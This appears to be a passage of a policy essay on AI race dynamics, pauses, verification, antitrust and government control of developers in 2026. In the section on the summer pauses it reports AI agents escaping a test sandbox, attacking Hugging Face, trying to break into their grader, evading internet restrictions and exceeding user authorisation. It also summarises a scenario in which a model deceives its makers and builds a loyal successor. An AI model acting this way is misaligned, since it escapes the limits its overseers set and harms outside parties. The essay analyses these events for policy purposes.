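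The threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing even if the sabotage would probably fail. In Roussel and colleagues' model, which does not include sabotage, a state that is level with its rival when C is 1 gets 0.57 by racing and 0.50 by pausing if the rival pauses. If successful sabotage would leave the racing state with 0, the payoff for a safe loss, a 13 per cent chance of success is enough to make pausing better. The threat turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, because a state would now pause if its rival paused but would still race if its rival raced.

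But a state has to know when to sabotage a rival's project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it. A takeoff could make both harder.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that satellites could easily observe a large government project in the desert. But a software intelligence explosion would run on chips that companies had already installed. The main evidence would be internal, such as how much research AI was doing and how quickly algorithms were improving. Even with inside access to Anthropic, METR could estimate the acceleration only within a wide range. A foreign intelligence service might steal similar data, but better security against model theft would also make that data harder to steal.

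A rival could also have little time to act. In the example with r = 2, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, the leader reaches four times its starting capability after nine months and the ceiling after eleven. A rival that would attack once the leader reaches four times its starting capability has two months to notice, decide and attack. If its intelligence reports are two months old, it learns that the leader has reached that point only when the leader is at the ceiling.

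If the rival acted once capability had doubled, after six months, it would have five months left, but the doubling might be ordinary commercial progress. The rival must therefore choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late. It would have much longer to decide if each doubling took only slightly less time than the last, as in Davidson and Houlden's median estimate.

Sabotage may also become less effective. AI systems that find and repair security flaws could protect a project from cyberattacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence would then depend on missiles, which a state might fire because it had misjudged what a data centre was doing. They expect deterrence to slow progress rather than stop it permanently, because destroying data centres would not erase better algorithms. Past examples such as the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme offer limited reassurance,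 because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Deterrence therefore looks more credible against a slow, visible bid for dominance than against a fast takeoff inside a company. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent and agreeing in advance on how states would respond to particular actions. Both measures would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, but they require some of the cooperation that deterrence is supposed to replace.

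### What could states verify?

Hardware is the easiest thing to verify. Governments could follow shipments of advanced chips, keep inventories and require chips to report their location. Hendrycks and colleagues propose these measures to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, but they could also support an agreement between major powers. Katzke and Futerman add that energy use, supply chains and the activities of researchers would make a superintelligence project hard to hide.

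They also argue that inspectors could easily distinguish such a project from civilian AI. That may be true of a separate government programme, but it is less true of recursive self-improvement. A company can use the same chips to serve customers one day and run automated AI researchers the next, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. In the long run, better algorithms may let states build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make even a complete inventory of advanced chips less useful.

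An agreement can hold with imperfect verification. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the US's own risk of losing control is 10 per cent, so verification only has to bring the perceived chance that China will build superintelligence from 20 to below 10 per cent. If better safety methods reduced the US's risk to 5 per cent, verification would have to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Progress on safety can therefore make an agreement harder to keep, because it makes building superintelligence look less dangerous.

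Inspections also create a security risk, because an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a project has slowed may learn how to copy it or where to attack it. An outside evaluator of the kind Fudenberg and Koh suggest for companies would reveal less, if both states trusted it.

Rival states can cooperate in some ways without inspections. Rendall and colleagues note that the US shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for preventing this, except those that would also help the rival build more capable AI.

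### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their September summit in the US, they also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the US government calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the two countries have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the stricter sense.

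The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the White House did not say when the incident channel would open, which incidents it would cover, or what information each side would share.

On 11 November, the Russian state report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that work on the dialogue had begun. The two countries were still setting up the channel for it. Bessent expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

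In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Such warnings could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither government would learn from them how fast the other was developing AI, which it would need to know before agreeing to pause.

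Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says the US is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, the two countries are more like the evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' model than like a clear leader and a laggard. In that model, whether evenly matched states pause depends on trust across a wide range of costs.

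## How have developers behaved as self-improvement has come closer?

### Promises to step aside or stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stages of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

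If rivals believed this promise, it would make a race safer. In the Oxford model, a follower that is content for a careful rival to win has low enmity, so the leader can spend more of its lead on safety. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. The promise also applies only if the rival is ahead, and in a close race each developer can believe that it will finish first.

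The charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, but OpenAI had published five newer principles in April. They contain no promise to step aside, according to index.vn's *openai updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* reports that Altman accepts OpenAI may at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects on safety problems before going further. That is a weaker commitment, because it has no trigger and OpenAI would remain a competitor. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the newer principles as the guide for its work. The 2018 clause was therefore probably a poor guide to what OpenAI would do by mid-2026.

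Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development on its own if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

One defence of this change comes from the Oxford model, in which a leader with a small lead can take few precautions before a rival overtakes it. But in that model the danger is also greatest when the race is close, which is when the new policy removes the promise.

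On 4 June, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or briefly halt work on the most capable models. It expected to slow down itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out Anthropic's requirements for a pause. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would only change who was in front.

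Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026). The call came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public.

Anthropic's offer alone does not show whether it thinks it is in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. A developer in a coordination game could make the offer sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain from making it, because its rivals might slow down while it kept racing. Anthropic's insistence on verification is slightly better evidence, since a developer that planned to cheat would prefer an agreement that nobody could check.

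In July, employees of AI developers published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase Amodei later used for his own plan. Employees have some power over developers because developers compete to hire them. Amodei says that when recruits join because of a safety practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice.

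### The pauses of summer 2026

The first large test of these positions was an accident in July. About 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first verifiable case of a major AI developer losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably its own agents.

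On 7 August, OpenAI said that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, and a month later it reported several weeks of partial pauses.

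OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Anthropic's delay in November, also included in the table, had a different cause.

| Developer and start | Preceding event | What stopped, and for how long |
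|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for models close to deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude's break-ins during tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments, the latter for several weeks |
| OpenAI, late September | Agent evaded internet restrictions | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
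| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks |

These pauses were all partial. The August pause covered only training aimed at deployment, plus one large run. The September pause was broader, but OpenAI's wording exempted weaker models and work without tools. These exemptions make sense if the danger comes from capable agents that can act on other computers, but they also let a developer keep improving its algorithms during a pause.

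If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, a developer that stopped all work for two weeks would fall about 8 per cent behind on that measure. The August pause probably set OpenAI back less than that, because much of its work continued. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began to release Astra six days later, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

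Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, four days after OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, and xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's broader pause.

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. Two days later, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, but initially restricted access to it.

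These dates show that nobody held back a finished model because OpenAI had slowed down. They are weaker evidence about whether rivals slowed their training, because a model released in August had begun training months earlier. A developer could also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for purely commercial reasons, since customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions. This may therefore be a case where competition rewards safety, a possibility Dafoe includes in his account of competitive pressure.

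### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown him how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

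When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He thinks current models are capable enough for this research, since they can deceive and carry out cyberattacks. He believes that spending an extra year or two on it before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

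His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with attention to the difficulty of verifying it.

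Anthropic committed only to the first step. This step restricts developers least, because they can still go as fast as before. But the other two steps depend on it because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can last only if firms learn quickly enough that a rival has sped up.

Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment to outside evaluators. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

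Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, disagreed. On 15 September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He seemed to suggest that companies do not need a shared limit on their pace if each holds back its models until they are ready. This is reasonable for faults that a company can find before release and that would harm the company afterwards. It is less reasonable for dangers that fall mostly on outsiders, or that arise while a company is using a model internally.

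Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as seeing a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance would not help in a true prisoner's dilemma, because each company would do better by racing even if it knew the other would slow down. If the companies mean what they say, they are in a coordination game, and outside evaluators could help by providing that assurance.

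The governments were less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The charge had some basis, because Amodei also wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, so that American developers have time to be careful without losing their lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists these conditions, which might make a slowdown safer for the United States but give China less reason to join one.

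### What developers had done by December

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The White House accord of September encouraged other companies to do something similar. However, thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, because they have commercial secrets to protect. For METR's report on Anthropic, the company gave METR enough access to estimate its acceleration but redacted much of the evidence.

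Developers mostly just talked about the second step. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Unlike Amodei's limit on the rate of progress, a limit on the final level of capability would let developers keep racing until they reached it.

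Anthropic took further steps alone. It delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, which is how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said a security incident was not the cause. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others were to follow.

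According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of an article critical of Amodei, he called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 27 per cent in six weeks. The delay goes further than Anthropic's February policy required, since the company did not have a large lead. But it affects only one stage of one model, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and methods in the meantime.

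Releases continued through the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to moderate the pace and had never planned to stop. By the end of the month, Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Google's releases show no sign of slowing. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents.

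### A speed limit on self-improvement

The most specific proposal in Amodei's second essay concerns recursive self-improvement. A newly trained model that advances the frontier would have to wait before helping to build later models, so that people could study it first. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself, with an exemption for safety work. Freedom Bunker describes the 14-day rule as already in force, but InfoCom and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describe it as planned.

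A fixed wait sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes. This rules out the runaway growth in which rounds shorten towards zero. It also slows a fast takeoff by a larger proportion than a slow one:

| Length of a round without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 days | 150 days | 180 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 120 days |
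| 10 days | 24 days | 70 days | 100 days |

Anthropic's own rule lengthens a 90-day round by only 16 per cent but more than doubles a 10-day round. These figures overstate the effect, because older models can keep doing research while the new one waits. A developer could also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which clearly "advances the frontier". Regulators would have to define that phrase, and how much the rule slowed developers would depend on the definition.

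A developer that waits alone falls behind one that doesn't. If two developers each need 90 days for a round and only one adds a 14-day wait to each round, that developer will be 84 days behind after six rounds, almost a full round. That may explain why Anthropic's voluntary wait is much shorter than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone.

The speed limit is one of Amodei's five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments that also cover internal use, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and the power to block training or deployment when safeguards don't keep up with capabilities. He published them shortly before the Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Some critics found the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want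 a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

### Why might developers want to slow down?

Developers give fear of disaster as their reason, and some of their staff clearly share that fear. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, echoed him. But fear does not explain the timing of the summer pauses, because the theoretical danger had been known for years. Developers stopped work when their own agents attacked someone.

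Security failures explain those pauses better. In each case, a system had escaped its limits, and the developer stopped roughly the kind of work that had gone wrong. A company repairing a dangerous product would do the same even if it gave no thought to human extinction. Anthropic's November delay fits this explanation less well, because no incident preceded it. But better protection for model weights also protects Anthropic's commercial lead from theft, so the delay could serve both safety and profit.

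Liability may also have been a motive, since a company whose agents break into other people's computers has good reason to prevent a second attack. But a company worried mainly about lawsuits would want legislation to shield it from them, whereas Amodei proposes that companies remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new safety rules. His proposal is evidence against liability being Anthropic's main motive, though it is weak evidence about OpenAI's.

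Critics most often accuse the leaders of wanting to protect their position. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's policy proposals would draw this accusation, and by September several people had made it. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, said that asking for both new regulation and an exemption from that law amounted to asking for barriers to entry.

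If all developers slow down together, they keep their current ranking, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning at the time. Amodei also wants stricter measures against distillation and the theft of model weights, two of the main ways followers catch up. Karpf objects that even if Amodei is sincere, a company with so much at stake in the race is a poor choice to set the race's speed.

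However, rules that apply only to frontier models would not affect most small companies. And a leader that expected self-improvement to widen its lead would gain more from racing than from a slowdown that preserved the current ranking, provided it could control its systems. A call for everyone to slow down makes commercial sense for a leader that fears being overtaken, but it also makes sense for one that fears losing control of its systems, so we can't infer the leader's motive from the call alone.

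The remaining explanation is that the warnings were publicity before a share sale. The June appeal came days after Anthropic's confidential filing, and the September essay appeared about two months before its shares began trading. Warnings that AI is extremely powerful could attract investors. But AI stocks fell in the week after the September essay, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own share sale. Amodei announced the six-week delay after Anthropic's sale was over. Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent that day, according to Actualno, although one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

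Several kinds of evidence could help separate these explanations. The charge that Anthropic's waiting period protects its advantage as an incumbent would look weaker if the company kept the wait after a rival clearly overtook it, and stronger if it dropped the wait then. The companies' positions on draft laws will show whether they support exemptions for small developers and oppose exemptions for themselves. Internal documents, which might emerge in lawsuits, could show whether executives were discussing disaster, legal exposure or market share when they decided to pause. Outside evaluators could report whether work resumed because a fault had been fixed or because a deadline had passed. None of this evidence was public by December, and motives may well differ between people in the same company.

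### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm. But they treat some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. A joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

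Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI policy, shows that the risk depends on how developers design the pause. He compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause in work on that model and on similar ones elsewhere:

| Design | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
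| Each developer has a separate contract with a shared auditor, which triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one firm's failed test still restricts another's output |
| Developers promise each other to pause | High, because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output |

Written commitments, duties to notify rivals and penalties for defection would make a pause reliable, but they would also give a court good evidence of an illegal agreement.

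A safety justification might not help even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI companies, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But companies that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

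By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had illegally coordinated a slowdown and so might have harmed their paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). To prove an agreement, the plaintiffs would need to show more than that the chief executives publicly endorsed the same idea.

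The companies disagreed about how much antitrust protection they needed. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lehane saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Both can be right, because conversations about safety are much less risky than an agreement about speed. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

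Antitrust officials from both parties have been sceptical that the law needs to change. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, thinks existing law is enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, says the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern and cited a 2014 policy that lets companies share information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the policy covers technical information, such as the signs of an attack, and does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or release dates.

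Developers have three lawful options for slowing down. Each can slow down on its own and let outside evaluators publish how fast it is moving, in the hope that rivals slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium requires no contract, but firms must be able to see each other's pace and expect each other to reciprocate. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific arrangement in advance, although its approval would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The safest option is a law that requires every frontier developer to stop at a specified threshold, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

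### Rehearsing the later stages

Nobody has yet observed how developers behave when AI does almost all the research, but some researchers have used role-play to explore it. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players represent governments and AI companies. Over a series of turns, they invest in research, choose policies and negotiate, while facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years.

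In the 43 games, races made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These outcomes resemble 2026 in some respects, especially in the importance of a sudden security failure. But the findings rest on the experience of the facilitators, who ran the games to teach participants about AI risks as well as to learn from them. Players also don't lose their money, job or country when they make a mistake. And because the games had similar rules, they shared the designers' assumptions, so the number of games is weak evidence of how often a real race would go the same way.

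*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a written scenario that drew on about 25 such exercises. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its research and leads a Chinese rival by only a few months. Its staff then find signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the scenario branches depending on how they vote.

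In the first branch, the committee votes to continue with quick fixes because China is so close behind. Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the second branch, the committee uses the lead to work on safety. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, confirms that the model has been deceiving its makers and shuts it down. It then builds systems whose reasoning people can read. The US government also gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals, which helps it stay ahead of China meanwhile. People survive, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

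The scenario makes the choice in the Oxford model concrete, because a short lead can improve safety only if the leading developer decides to use it that way. It also raises a practical question that the formal models leave out, which is who inside a company has the authority to stop. But its authors chose what each vote would lead to. They could have written that the quick fixes worked, or that China overtook OpenBrain during the slowdown, and the existing branches don't show how likely either outcome would be.

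Such exercises could provide better evidence if organisers ran the same game many times and changed one rule, such as how soon players learn that a rival has sped up. Fernández Domingos and Han did something similar in their experiment by varying the risk of disaster.

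## How could a government take control of AI developers?

Owning part of a company does not always give a government control of it. In 2025 the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel but got no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A state-backed Chinese investor owns only 1 per cent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, yet appoints one of the subsidiary's three directors. Full nationalisation transfers ownership to the state, but a government can also control a company without owning any of it. Under soft nationalisation, it leaves the owners in place and uses law, contracts and security rules to decide what their company may do. Control matters more than ownership for the race between AI developers, because whoever has control decides how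 fast a developer goes and whether it works with its rivals.

### One project or many levers

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He did not think a start-up could handle superintelligence or keep it from foreign spies, and he expected officials to realise this as the models improved. He compared this effort to the Manhattan Project, but he thought developers and cloud providers might join through contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the government would not have to buy the companies.

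Others expect the government to add one form of control at a time and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They point out that private investors have put more than $1 trillion into the industry, and that Google and Meta have built AI so deeply into their businesses that a government would struggle to separate it from the rest. A takeover would also end the competition that American officials credit for their country's lead. On this view, milder measures can meet almost every security need.

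The table groups the main levers and gives examples of their use up to December 2026.

| Kind of lever | Mild form | Strong form | Examples so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and management | Inspectors inside the company | Officials on the board or choosing executives | Voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside audits |
| Joint projects | Contracts for particular tasks | AI teams merged into a federal agency | Pentagon contracts with developers |
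| Limits on development, customers and use | Reports on large training runs | Licences and bans | A reporting rule of 2023, revoked in 2025 |
| Computing power | A register of chips | State allocation of data centres | Export controls on advanced chips since 2022 |
| Staff and security | Background checks and security audits | Travel limits and classified research | Security clearances for secret contracts |
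| Ownership and profit | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company | Talks about a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI |

Most of these examples are mild forms of control, which fits the gradual view better than Aschenbrenner's, although the date he predicted has not arrived. The two predictions also overlap, because a government that chose a developer's executives, classified its research and allocated its chips would have a national project even if the developer stayed privately owned.

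### What US law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to a general power to direct companies. It lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defence and to fill them before other orders. He can also allocate materials and facilities, so he could give one AI project priority for chips or data-centre time. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence.

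It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act lets the president change what a company makes. Under the Act's regulations, a supplier may refuse a priority order if the buyer will not meet its established terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item. An AI developer could argue that its limits on use are among those terms, and that a model without them is a product it does not sell. The government could reply that the exception for terms of sale covers matters such as payment, and that a company cannot use it to get around the Act's purpose.

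Two other parts of the Act could affect the pace of AI development. One lets the government collect information from industry. In 2023, President Biden used it to order developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. The other protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. This could give developers another lawful way to slow down together, but only if the government wanted them to.

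Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain chips or technology abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, because the law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export to that person's country. A strict rule could keep many foreign researchers away from frontier work. But export controls don't let the government order a company to train a model, or to stop training one for domestic use.

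Eminent domain lets a government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Officials need authority from Congress to use this power. They could probably take model weights and trade secrets as well as buildings, but the staff would be free to resign.

The Supreme Court set the main limit on presidential seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The court ruled against him six to three, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is greatest when he acts with the authority of Congress and weakest when he acts against its will.

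The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A 1948 conscription law lets the president seize a plant that refuses certain orders for goods meant only for the armed forces, a description that doesn't fit a general-purpose AI model well. The president would have clear legal authority to seize a frontier developer only under a new law.

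Even with these limits, the government can choose its own suppliers. It can set conditions in its contracts and exclude a supplier that endangers sensitive systems. In 2026 the Trump administration used this power against Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used its model, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

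On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

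Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Some agencies blocked Claude within hours of Trump's order. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the Pentagon contract was worth.

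Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. Hegseth had relied on a procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, that protects national security systems from sabotage by an "adversary". It lets him exclude a supplier from those systems, but not exclude it from other agencies or stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. He must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had considered any.

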